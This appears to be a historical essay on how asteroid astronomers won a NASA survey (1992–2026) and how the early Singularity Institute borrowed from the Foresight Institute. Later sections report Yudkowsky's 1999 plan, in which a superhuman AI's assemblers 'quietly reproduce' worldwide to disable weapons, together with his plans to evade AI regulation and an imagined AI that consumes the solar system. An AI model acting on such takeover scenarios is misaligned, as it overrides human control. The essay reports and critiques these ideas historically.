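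The *Nature* paper became known for its comparisons with other causes of death. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told newspaper readers that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* credits the paper with odds of 1 in 20,000 for a crash, 1 in 40,000 for an impact and 1 in 60,000 for a tornado. The figure for impacts matches an interval of a million years rather than 500,000. Both intervals are well within the uncertainty, but only the shorter one, which gives odds of 1 in 20,000, supports Ball's comparison. The odds of dying in a crash are also much more reliable, because they come from counting actual deaths.

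The same arithmetic shows why the astronomers cared most about large objects. The 1992 panel assumed that an explosion like the one at Tunguska happens somewhere on Earth every 300 years and devastates 5,000 square kilometres, about 1/100,000 of the planet's surface. A person's yearly risk is then 1 in 30,000,000, one-fifteenth of the risk from the rare global catastrophe.

### Four-metre asteroids at Los Alamos

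In January 1992, Rather held the interception workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and invited many former colleagues from the nuclear weapons laboratories. Morrison (2003) recalls that a few astronomers got last-minute invitations. The dominant figure was Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb and a leading supporter of SDI.

Teller's protégé Lowell Wood had argued in a 1990 report that any asteroid more than 4 metres across would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact. He thought this happened about once a year, causing an average of $60 million in damage and hundreds of deaths annually. At that rate, impacts would have killed tens of thousands of people during the twentieth century, yet nobody had fully documented even one death. The atmosphere destroys small objects high above the ground. Morrison and colleagues cited other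 scientists' computer models, in which a rocky asteroid has to be more than about 50 metres wide to be a serious hazard.

Morrison and Shoemaker explained this in the first session. Nobody asked a question, so they assumed the audience agreed. The weapons scientists then gave one talk after another on how to shoot down 4-metre asteroids.

The choice of size decided what sort of defence to build. Astronomers can find a 1 km asteroid decades before it hits, so engineers can wait to design a response until they need one. Nobody would see a 4-metre asteroid until the last moment, so the only defence would be missiles kept ready to launch at all times. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about the size of an intercontinental missile.

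Other proposals dealt with large objects. One was to send a string of nuclear warheads to dig a hole in an asteroid so that a bigger bomb could explode deep inside it. Teller suggested developing a bomb a million times more powerful than any in existence. In an after-dinner speech he was more restrained, and said the first priority was to learn more about the objects. But he also wanted to practise on asteroids that passed near the Earth, with nuclear explosives if necessary.

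Chapman asked the organizers to leave his name off the report's list of co-authors, and later put his criticisms in an appendix to the full proceedings. Rather had kept reporters out, which made them more suspicious, and several newspapers suggested that Cold War scientists were looking for new work. According to Time, some opponents spent the summer trying to keep any mention of nuclear weapons out of the final report. Then astronomers briefly warned that Comet Swift-Tuttle might hit the Earth in 2126. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who oversaw the report, said the false alarm had "brought everyone's thinking into focus". Both sides compromised, and the report came out in November.

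By the spring of 1992 Teller accepted that small asteroids were not a problem, and by January 1993 he had apparently accepted a search from the ground, but he continued to support nuclear experiments. At a 1993 meeting in Erice, Sicily, Morrison and the other Spaceguard astronomers opposed the experiments, as did Shoemaker and Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who had organized the meeting. The final statement recorded that "many of us" thought testing could wait until there was a specific threat, and Morrison writes that "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller.

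### Did the astronomers help to justify weapons in space?

Felicity Mellor of Imperial College London thought the astronomers were partly to blame. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) argued that asteroid research had helped make war in space seem legitimate. In her view, the astronomers had presented the hazard as a story in which technology saves the Earth, and this led them towards a military solution.

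A good deal of evidence supports this. Scientists discussed nuclear explosives at Snowmass in 1981, and the engineers who persuaded the House committee recommended SDI technology by name. Morrison wrote a chapter with Teller for a 1994 book on the hazard, although they called in it for open, democratic decisions and presented the case for prompt experiments as Teller's alone. Carl Sagan, the best-known astronomer in the country, had raised a related worry years before Mellor, that a "madman" could use deflection technology to steer an asteroid into the Earth. At one point he wondered whether scientists should look for asteroids at all.

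Morrison's account of the meetings, published four years before Mellor's paper, already contains the astronomers' defence. They had contradicted the weapons scientists from the first session, and at Erice they opposed Teller's tests to his face. Their survey also weakened the case for missiles on standby, because it would normally give decades of warning. The 1992 panel emphasized that it was not proposing a "quick-response defense system".

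This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the astronomers wanted weapons in space. It is less effective against Mellor, because people can make weapons easier to justify while opposing them. Comets also weaken the astronomers' defence. The panel admitted that a long-period comet might give two years' warning or less and would need "a different class of response". That short warning was the best argument anyone had for preparing nuclear interceptors in advance. The two groups also kept practical ties after Los Alamos. In 1998 Chapman wrote that Worden and Stuart Nozette, another advocate within the defence establishment, had helped get funding for some of the telescope searches.

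## How the study became a funded asteroid survey, 1993 to 2011

Morrison presented the plan for six telescopes to a House subcommittee on 23 March 1993. His panel had finished the report, which the House had requested, more than a year earlier, but NASA did not commit to a survey until 1998. In *Hearing Statement*, Morrison (2002) recalled that there had been very little support outside the House science committee for dealing with the hazard.

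That committee could ask for studies and write instructions into NASA's authorization bills, but it couldn't pay for telescopes, because Congress decides spending in separate appropriations bills. NASA also had little enthusiasm for the job, because its main business was space missions and the panel wanted telescopes on the ground. As late as 2002, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, argued that NASA should have no part in a larger survey if astronomers did it from the ground, according to the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), a report on a later bill.

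### A comet strikes Jupiter

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, which Shoemaker had helped discover, hit Jupiter one after another. They released energy equal to millions of megatons of TNT and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth, according to NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*. The astronomers had based their case on craters and statistical averages, but now television viewers could see the effects of a large impact.

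In the same week, the House science committee, which was already working on NASA's authorization bill, added a passage directing the agency to catalogue, "to the extent practicable", every comet and asteroid more than 1 km across whose orbit crosses the Earth's. NASA was to finish within ten years, working with the Defense Department and foreign space agencies. The 1992 panel had allowed 25 years for a less complete search, which no one had yet funded.

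The committee also wanted a plan and a five-year budget by 1 February 1995. In August 1994 NASA appointed Shoemaker to lead the group that would write them. Its members included Morrison, Alan Harris of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Canavan of Los Alamos and John Darrah of Air Force Space Command. The comet had led to another study within weeks, but NASA's spending did not change much for almost four years.

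### Shoemaker's plan for $24 million

Shoemaker's group reported in June 1995, four months late. It estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects larger than 1 km and that astronomers had found only about 7% of them. It put the chance that one of the undiscovered objects would hit the Earth during an average American's lifetime at about one in a thousand, which works out to about one impact every 75,000 years. The interval in the 1992 report was much longer, at 500,000 years, probably because the 1995 figure counts every object over 1 km, including many too small to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

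The new plan was cheaper than the old one because electronic detectors had improved. Research sponsored by the Air Force had produced large detectors that were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency and could be read quickly by computers, so a smaller telescope could now do what had previously required a larger one. The plan needed two telescopes with mirrors of about 2 metres, one of which was already under construction, and one or two existing telescopes of about 1 metre.

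The group asked for $24 million over five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. It compared this proposal with what would happen if NASA went on as before.

| Programme | Large objects found after ten years | When the search reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Existing searches, at about $1 million a year | About 25% | Mid-21st century |
| Shoemaker's plan | 60–70% | About 2011 |
| Shoemaker's plan with Air Force and foreign help | 90% | 2006 |

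Only the last version would meet the House committee's deadline, and nobody had worked out what it would cost the Air Force.

Morrison (2000) wrote in *NEO News* that NASA "effectively rejected" the report's recommendations in its cover letter to Congress. He was writing from memory five years later, and he was hardly neutral, having helped write the plan. But NASA's spending supports his account. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* puts NASA's 1997 search budget at about $1 million, the same as before the plan.

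Shoemaker tried again on 10 April 1997, when he told the House subcommittee that $4 million a year would be enough to find 90% of the large asteroids. NASA could have afforded this, since it was about 0.03% of the $13.5 billion that the president had requested for the agency. But it was also about two-fifths of the grants programme that the searches shared with the rest of planetary astronomy. Funding the searches at that level would have required new money or cuts to other astronomers' grants, which probably explains the delay better than the total cost does.

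Later that month the committee put $3.4 million a year for a "Near Earth Object Survey" into NASA's next authorization bill, according to the House Committee on Science's *Civilian Space Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1998 and 1999* (1997). The bill never became law. Shoemaker died that year in Australia, where he was studying impact craters.

### Second-hand telescopes

While the plan for new telescopes made no progress, several groups adapted old ones. The Lowell Observatory in Arizona had acquired a 0.6-metre telescope from Ohio Wesleyan University in 1990 and rebuilt it for asteroid searches. In 1995 JPL and the Air Force began the Near-Earth Asteroid Tracking (NEAT) project, using a 1-metre telescope in Hawaii that the Air Force had built to watch satellites. In 1998 the Air Force was still lending NEAT the telescope for only six nights a month.

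The most important of these projects was the Lincoln Near-Earth Asteroid Research program, or LINEAR, run by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory with money from the Air Force and NASA. It used the same type of 1-metre satellite-tracking telescope, at White Sands in New Mexico, with one of the new detectors. Satellites and asteroids look much alike through such a telescope, since both are faint points that move against the stars. Landis and colleagues report that the telescope observed each patch of sky five times a night, about 15 minutes apart, and covered nearly 9,000 square degrees a month, more than a fifth of the sky.

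Covering so much sky made up for the modest mirror. A large telescope pointed at a small area can detect fainter asteroids, but it misses everything outside it. Harris calculated that about half the improvement the survey needed would come from searching more sky each month, and the rest from detecting somewhat fainter objects.

In May 1998, Chapman estimated in testimony to Congress that LINEAR, which had been running for only a few months, was finding nearly twice as many potentially hazardous asteroids as all the other projects together. The Air Force had paid to develop the detectors and build the telescopes for its own reasons, so NASA could now have a survey without buying what either panel had recommended.

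### The false alarm of March 1998

On 11 March 1998 an astronomer announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, might hit Earth in 2028. The story made headlines around the world. The next day, according to the newspapers, astronomers found new data that ruled out a collision.

In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) gave Congress a more embarrassing account of the false alarm. The data needed to show that the asteroid was safe had been on the internet for two and a half months, but the few people who calculated such orbits worked part-time or unpaid and had not examined the data closely. Once they did, it took them only hours to rule out an impact. Chapman argued that a survey also had to pay for people to check orbits, because telescopes that found ten times as many asteroids would otherwise produce more false alarms.

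The false alarm came at a good moment for the campaign, because *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet on course for the Earth, was in cinemas that May and *Armageddon* was due in the summer. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* mentioned both films on the day of the next House hearing. Morrison later listed the XF11 episode and several television documentaries among the events around the time that NASA changed its mind. He said he wasn't sure of the exact order, and he didn't claim that the publicity caused the change. It may have helped, but the timing is the only evidence that it did.

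### The hearing of 21 May 1998

Chapman told the subcommittee that "we are not conducting the Spaceguard Survey". Astronomers had found about 245 of the estimated 2,000 large asteroids, or 12%, and at the current rate they would need nearly a century to reach 90%.

Carl Pilcher, who ran NASA's solar system research, said NASA was committed to finding 90% of the objects larger than 1 km within a decade and had doubled the search budget to $3 million a year, according to *Asteroids*, a memo for NASA's legislative affairs office (Cherry, 1998). He said NASA was following all of Shoemaker's recommendations except the dedicated 2-metre telescope, because improving existing telescopes could be enough. The memo also quotes him as giving five to six years for the same goal, but in his written testimony he gave only the ten-year figure.

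The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, complained that NASA could find $50 million for Vice President Gore's project to transmit pictures of the Earth, but not a few million to look for asteroids. He also praised Brown, by then the committee's senior Democrat, for his long work on the subject. The campaign had thus kept its support in the committee after the Republicans took over in 1995. Canavan testified that the search budget was still a third to a half too low.

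Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat, said the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action, and he and Rohrabacher told each witness to write a two-page plan. In *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, Chapman (1998) replied on 9 June that NASA's money would bring the four existing American searches to full operation but do little more. He thought the survey still needed either another 2-metre telescope or about six of the Air Force's 1-metre ones. He asked Congress for a separate budget line, "not to be taken from existing scientific research programs".

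### A NASA commitment, not an order

Landis and colleagues, the National Research Council's interim report, and the Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) all treat the 1998 goal as an order from Congress, but none of them names an act that contained it. *Defending Planet Earth* lists the goal as the first of two mandates from Congress and gives a public-law number only for the second, from 2005.

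The texts from the 1990s fit better with a decision by NASA. The House committee's July 1994 text set a ten-year period, but it was only an amendment to a bill, and its target was all the large objects rather than 90% of them. The 1997 bill included money for a survey, but the House *Summary of Activities of the Committee on Science* (1999) lists it separately from the 16 measures that became law during that two-year Congress.

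In May 1998 Chapman told the subcommittee that NASA had "recently adopted" the goal as an unfunded part of its strategic plan. In his testimony, Pilcher described NASA as "committed to achieving the goal" and did not mention an order from Congress. When NASA opened an office at JPL to coordinate the search, he again spoke of "our goals" in the agency's press release. The best evidence that Congress had not ordered the full survey is Chapman's action plan, which asked Congress to "mandate" it in an authorization bill. Seven years later the House committee still called the target "NASA's current goal".

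The Spaceguard goal was therefore a commitment that NASA made under pressure from one House committee. The 1992 panel had chosen the minimum size of 1 km, the committee added the ten-year deadline in 1994, and Shoemaker's group changed "all" to 90% because no survey can be sure of finding everything. With the doubled budget and the new office, the campaign had reached the third rung, a funded programme, but not yet the fourth, a numerical target in law.

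### From 12% to 90%

The effect on discoveries was quick. Morrison circulated these counts of new near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km.

| Half-year | LINEAR | All other searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1998 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| July–December 1998 | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| January–June 1999 | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| July–December 1999 | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| January–June 2000 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

The discovery rate more than doubled in two years, and LINEAR made 132 of the 182 discoveries. The other searches hardly improved. Most of the Spaceguard Survey's early success therefore came from one project that the Air Force had helped create.

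By the end of June 2000 astronomers knew of 410 large asteroids, and Morrison announced that the survey was about half complete. Two years earlier they had known of 245, which was then only 12% of the estimated total. Much of the increase came from a new estimate of the total, which had fallen from about 2,000 to about 900. Under the old estimate, 410 would have been about 20%. The new estimate meant there were fewer asteroids to worry about, and also cut the number that astronomers had to find from 1,800 to 810.

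Harris thought Morrison's celebration was premature. By his count, 550 of the 900 had still been missing a year earlier, and astronomers had found 90 of them since. If they went on finding the same fraction of the missing asteroids each year, the number still missing after t years would be

550 × e^(−t/T), where T = 550/90.

Harris gave T as 8 years and predicted that the survey would reach 90% around 2015. But 550 divided by 90 is about 6.1. The number missing would then fall to 90, a tenth of the total, after

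6.1 × ln(550/90) ≈ 11 years,

or in about 2010. Harris also warned that the last asteroids would be harder to find than this formula assumes, so the corrected date should have been too optimistic.

The forecast was right. Landis and colleagues report that NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. The match was partly luck, because the search changed when the NASA-funded Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona improved greatly and overtook LINEAR in 2005. The date is also close to 2011, the year Shoemaker's group had forecast for its own plan without Air Force help, although NASA never built the dedicated telescope it had turned down in 1998.

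The 90% is an estimate, because nobody can count the asteroids that remain undiscovered. Astronomers usually judge an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a small pale one can look as bright as a large dark one. The National Research Council noted that near-Earth objects were paler than astronomers had assumed, and so at least 10% smaller on average. A NASA infrared satellite launched in December 2009 reduced the uncertainty, because it measured the heat from asteroids and could detect dark ones more easily. It found 135 new near-Earth objects before NASA put it into hibernation in February 2011.

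The survey cost NASA very little. The charter for the 2002 hearing at which Morrison testified gives the search budget as $3.5 million in each of the two previous years. Ten years at that rate would cost $35 million, less than the 1992 panel had wanted for telescopes alone, though this leaves out what the Air Force spent. The funding was also not very secure. According to the National Research Council, Congress provided a separate budget line of $1.6 million for 1999 but later dropped it, and NASA had to take money from other programmes to cover the multi-year grants it had already awarded.

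### The 2005 law and its 140-metre target

As the list of large asteroids filled up, attention moved to smaller ones. At the 2002 hearing Morrison suggested objects 200 to 300 metres across as a logical next target, because he thought they posed the greatest danger of tsunamis. Weiler thought it was too early to extend the survey at all.

Rohrabacher went ahead anyway and introduced a bill named after Brown in June 2004, but the House took no action on it. He tried again in March 2005 with a version that covered objects down to 100 metres and authorized $20 million for each of the next two years, nearly six times what NASA had been spending. The science committee approved it by voice vote in May. Congress then added a revised survey requirement to that year's NASA authorization act, raising the size threshold to 140 metres. *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey*, in the U.S. Code,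 sets a goal of cataloguing 90% of objects that size or larger within 15 years of 30 December 2005.

This was the fourth rung, and no one disputes that Congress ordered it. The astronomers had met their first goal, which was never law, with a few million dollars a year. They then obtained a law for the larger survey, but the National Research Council found in its interim report that the administration had never requested new money for it and Congress had never provided any. The council concluded that the existing telescopes could not meet the 2020 deadline. The larger survey was also much harder than the first, because an asteroid 140 metres across reflects only about a fiftieth as much light as a 1 km asteroid made of the same material, and there are far more of the smaller ones.

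In late 2026 the 140-metre target is almost six years overdue. Nearly 20 years after the law, the Texas Republican Brian Babin told a House hearing that astronomers had catalogued only 44% of the target objects, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. At the same hearing, Representative Foushee objected to a proposed 47% cut to NASA's science directorate, which pays for the search. NASA's main hope of finishing the survey is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for asteroids from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In January 2023 Landis and colleagues gave its launch date as 2027 and thought it could complete the survey within a decade of launch, with help from large telescopes on the ground. On that schedule, NASA would reach the target by about 2037, about 17 years late.

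## What the Singularity Institute took from Foresight, 1999 to 2003

While the astronomers were pressing NASA for a survey, Yudkowsky was planning an organization that would ask governments for nothing and preferably avoid their attention. He drafted *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999 and posted it to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, seven months before the Singularity Institute was founded. Yudkowsky (1999) used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He referred repeatedly to Foresight and Drexler, on subjects including the danger he feared and the size of a board of directors.

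### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and AI the best way to prevent that. He feared gray goo less than "nanowar", a war fought with weapons made possible by molecular nanotechnology. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that helped prevent nuclear war, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He expected powerful organizations to develop nanoweapons as fast as they could and then use them for blackmail or attack. He admitted he found the details hard to picture, although he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, in 1990 or 1991.

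He then estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2012, and later moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the transfer of human minds into computers, in 2040.

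On these numbers, AI would come about ten years too late, so Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target and thought 2005 would be better. Even the 2010 target meant doing 20 years' work in ten. He thought this was plausible because AI was relatively easy to speed up, whereas uploading was much too far behind.

His method for choosing between plans was to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results and take the plan with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%, while another lowers these to 20% and 45%. If the Singularity is worth S, a nanowar costs N and everything else counts as zero, the second action is better when

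0.45S − 0.20N > 0.50S − 0.30N,

which simplifies to N > S/2. Anyone who thinks that a nanowar would be at least half as bad as the Singularity would be good should therefore choose the second action, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky wrote that he never did the arithmetic in practice, but he did use the principle. For example, he thought that people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI projects, because the infighting would hold back both and make nanowar more likely.

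The example leaves out the possibility that the AI destroys humanity. Including it would not defeat the case for speed if a nanowar were otherwise certain, since even a risky AI would be better. But it would matter a great deal if haste made the AI more dangerous, or if the nanowar was never coming. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, when Yudkowsky's 95% window closed.

The plan for ending the race also depended on Drexler's ideas. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI with a small laboratory could probably invent molecular nanotechnology, which he called "drextech", in a couple of days. The AI's assemblers would then "go forth into the world, and quietly reproduce" until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. This would have broken the main rule in the draft Foresight Guidelines, which prohibited replicators that can copy themselves in the wild.

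The Singularity Institute therefore began as a project to build superhuman AI quickly. Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" in which the institute has a working seed AI and is almost ready to run it, but the directors lose their nerve or insist on rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realized only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

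Foresight had long argued that responsible people should develop nanotechnology before anyone else did. Yudkowsky kept the idea of a race but wanted responsible people to win it with AI instead of nanotechnology.

### Foresight as a yardstick

The borrowing is easiest to prove in the plan's budget and staffing. Yudkowsky had trouble finding out what it cost to run a nonprofit, so he looked at Foresight, which had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff members in 1999, not counting its European branch. He used these numbers to judge what an institute with a budget between about $100,000 and $1 million could do. For his own institute he wanted about $100,000 to start and $300,000 in reserve, enough to keep it going for three years. Each year's budget would be about a quarter of what Foresight spent in 1997, enough to pay for little more than two programmers.

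He also looked at Foresight's board, which had only three directors. He had read on websites that the law required a chairperson, vice-chair, treasurer and secretary, so he concluded that he needed a lawyer. The board's size mattered because he had few candidates. He and the other person he most wanted as a director would probably also be employees, and California let employees fill no more than 49% of a board.

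Foresight was a tax-exempt educational charity, as was the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to overcome human limits. Yudkowsky wanted the same tax status for his institute but thought it would count as a scientific charity because it would do its own research.

All of this was public information. Yudkowsky complained that the plan would have been much easier to write with "the detailed history of Foresight", which suggests he knew little about how the organization worked internally. He wanted his own institute to publish its accounts, including everyone's salary, partly so that the next group would not have this problem.

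In his best-known remark about Drexler, Yudkowsky wrote that he aspired to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI." The AI pioneer John McCarthy had once said that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, and Yudkowsky hoped that one Drexler and another 0.3 Manhattan Projects would be enough. He evidently had in mind Drexler the theorist, because he was extremely reluctant to run an organization, thought he had the wrong personality for it, and advertised in the plan for someone else to do it.

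Yudkowsky wanted Drexler's endorsement because it might help him get early access to nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came before AI, the next best thing would be to have an AI design ready for the immensely powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He thought he would probably get early access if Zyvex and similar laboratories already knew who he was.

### Foresight gatherings in 2000 and 2001

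Foresight's members discussed their guidelines at a May 2000 weekend in Palo Alto titled "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity". The invitation, Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), promised 200 participants and workshops of 10, 25 or 80 people, and listed AI among nine headline topics. The organizers rejected the view that nothing useful could be predicted about life beyond a Singularity, and wanted to influence the outcome by spreading ideas and designing open-source software to refine them.

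On 18 May, the day before the meeting, Yudkowsky published a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a seed AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a note that he had "rushed out" this version in time for the gathering, which shows that he wanted Foresight's members to read it. He and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute less than ten weeks after the meeting, but the timing doesn't show that the meeting led to the founding.

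The new design also changed the strategy. The original plan called for thousands of volunteer programmers and a whole industry based on an open-source AI, because Yudkowsky thought the task was too big for any one project. By September 2000 he believed a private team might build a seed AI with far fewer resources, and he marked much of the plan obsolete.

That month he was due to present the institute's plan at Foresight's next gathering. The programme, Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), told members that he had a plan for making machine intelligence "happen sooner—because in his view we need it right now". On the same Sunday, Jacobstein was to speak about preventing accidents and abuse of nanotechnology, and Peter Thiel about PayPal, the payments company he had co-founded. Thiel later became an important donor to the Singularity Institute and may have first heard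 of the institute that weekend, although the programme doesn't show who attended which talk.

In the spring of 2001, Foresight's news site carried two announcements from Yudkowsky and identified him as a Senior Associate, one of Foresight's committed supporters. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he invited readers to a special interest group on the Singularity at that weekend's gathering. *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary* asked for comments on a draft about how to make an AI benevolent, which he hoped to discuss with members in person.

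Drexler endorsed the Singularity Institute soon afterwards. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the finished version of the draft, includes his statement, signed as chairman of the Foresight Institute, that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". Yudkowsky had originally wanted Drexler's support as a way into nanotechnology laboratories, but Drexler praised the work on making AI safe, which had barely featured in the plan eighteen months earlier.

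### Two sets of guidelines

The Singularity Institute published its *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 14 June 2001, exactly a year after Foresight published its guidelines. The shared date is probably a coincidence, since *Creating Friendly AI*, which explained the background to the SIAI guidelines, came out the next day and had been due in mid-June. Both groups wrote voluntary rules for a technology that did not yet exist, and both presented early versions to Foresight's members.

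The contents have much less in common. Foresight's drafters openly followed the rules for recombinant DNA, but Yudkowsky, in his preface to *Creating Friendly AI*, traced the SIAI Guidelines only to his own analysis and mentioned no earlier rules. Several of SIAI's recommendations concern how an AI should learn its "supergoal", the goal that all its other goals serve. The table compares two of them, and a principle from *Creating Friendly AI*, with the nearest Foresight rules.

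| Subject | Foresight's rules | The Singularity Institute's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the machine | Artificial replicators must be unable to copy themselves in the wild | A safe design must not depend on limiting the AI's intelligence |
| Changes to its instructions | Encryption makes a replicator fail if an error alters its blueprint | Recommendation 3 covers changes to the AI's supergoal |
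| Record of its origins | Audit trails help people trace a replicator | Recommendation 5 asks the AI to examine how people made it |
| Enforcement | Voluntary at first, with legal penalties possible later | Voluntary, with no means of compelling anyone |

The difference comes from what the machines can do. A replicator that needs an artificial vitamin stops working when the vitamin runs out, because it cannot think of a substitute. Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain a superhuman AI by force. He also warned that any safeguard that relied on the AI being less intelligent or believing something false might work well for a while but would fail in the long run. The AI therefore had to want to be safe, and to keep wanting this as it rewrote itself.

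Recommendation 5 shows how this was supposed to work. Suppose a programmer means to tell an AI to protect human life but enters the wrong instruction. An AI that simply obeyed its instructions would keep the error. Under the recommendation, the AI would consider why the instruction was there, trace it to a slip rather than the programmer's intentions, and give it no weight. But the AI would need to tell a slip from a change of mind, and the text gave little detail on how. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the institute had not rigorously defined "programmers' intentions", or "valid", "good" and "mistaken" in other recommendations.

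Yudkowsky described a catastrophe resembling gray goo that a sceptic might imagine. An AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone. In both stories, a machine consumes the world while doing what its makers built it to do. Yudkowsky answered that everyone who hears the story recognizes this as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement would too. No comparable answer was available for gray goo, because a replicator can't understand human judgement.

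### Hibbard's case for regulation

Neither group trusted legislators much, but Foresight accepted that some of its rules might eventually become law. In the *Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the rules if that failed. Drexler had argued that a ban would drive research underground or abroad, and Yudkowsky planned for both. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries, moving the project to Australia or China if necessary, and preparing for programmers to contribute anonymously.

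By 2001 Yudkowsky's tone was milder, but the contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* still had minus signs next to "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" (Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research). He expected any AI regulations Congress passed to be "completely unworkable". He also thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well.

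Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this view in May 2003, a month after the House hearing on nanotechnology. He had noticed that members of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, disliked the idea of regulation when they discussed the testimony to Brad Sherman's committee. Hibbard argued that researchers' good intentions would matter little because the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers rather than $5,000 ones. The owners of those computers would choose the AIs' goals, which would be profits for companies and political and military power for governments. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, through an agency to monitor AI development and laws like those on unsafe cars and pollution.

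Yudkowsky answered within a day, in a message headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He thought few people wanted to destroy the world and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a particular set of values could just as easily give it fair ones. Anyone else would get something they had not asked for, so people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

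He also wrote that no guidelines he could produce would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. He did not intend the guidelines to compel anyone, and he saw no chance of enforcing Friendly AI on a person who opposed it. He conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and that it was "alarming" not to have the full specification yet. But he was talking only about AIs that could improve themselves very fast. He said he might treat AI as ordinary politics if it arrived gradually and officials could understand the choices involved.

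Hibbard denied that he expected gradual progress or thought safe AI would be easy. In his reply, he pointed out that government workers already regulated nuclear power, which is also complicated, and that Americans had used the political process to stop construction of new nuclear plants because they doubted the plants were safe. He accepted that regulation might fail, but considered unsafe AI certain without it.

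Yudkowsky's point about competence is a serious objection to Hibbard's proposal, because an inspector can't check for a property that nobody knows how to specify. It is a weaker objection to regulation in general, because a government can measure a computer's size without understanding the AI that runs on it, and can stop a project without knowing how to make it safe. Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because they might let people create intelligence by brute force without understanding it. The nuclear comparison supports a rule based on computer size better than it supports Hibbard's. Twenty years later Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs.

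The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. But he still thought the group had contempt for the democratic process and for ordinary people, which reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Common roots on the Extropians list

Many of these similarities could instead have come from the Extropians list, an online discussion group whose members talked about nanotechnology, AI and life extension. The two institutes may have resembled each other because their supporters had been reading the same messages there for years. Yudkowsky cited a discussion on the list as one of his sources on nanowar in the plan, and he posted the plan there too. In 2001 he sent the list the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* that the institute was, in his words, circulating "in the community first".

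This explanation accounts well for opinions common in those circles, such as dislike of regulation, but poorly for Foresight's budget and board, which Yudkowsky could have learned about only by looking at Foresight. The table gives a grade for each similarity, on the same scale used for the name "Spaceguard" and the asteroid workshops.

| Similarity to Foresight | Could the Extropians list explain it? | Grade of evidence |
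|---|---|---|
| Estimates of budget and staff, and questions about the board | No | Acknowledged by Yudkowsky |
| Status as a tax-exempt charity | Partly, since he also cited the Extropy Institute | Acknowledged by Yudkowsky |
| Drexler as a model for a theorist | No, since he named Drexler himself | Acknowledged by Yudkowsky |
| Fear of nanotechnological war | Yes, and he cited the list | Shared people and texts |
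| Belief that bans move research elsewhere | Yes | Shared people and texts |
| Publishing voluntary guidelines | Possibly | Shared people |
| Hope of support from software millionaires | Yes | Resemblance |
| A machine that consumes the world | Yes | Resemblance |

The guidelines are the hardest item to trace to Foresight. By the time Yudkowsky published his own, he belonged to Foresight and had appeared on the same day's programme as the man who redrafted its guidelines, so he very probably knew about them. That could explain why he wrote guidelines at all, but not what he put in them.

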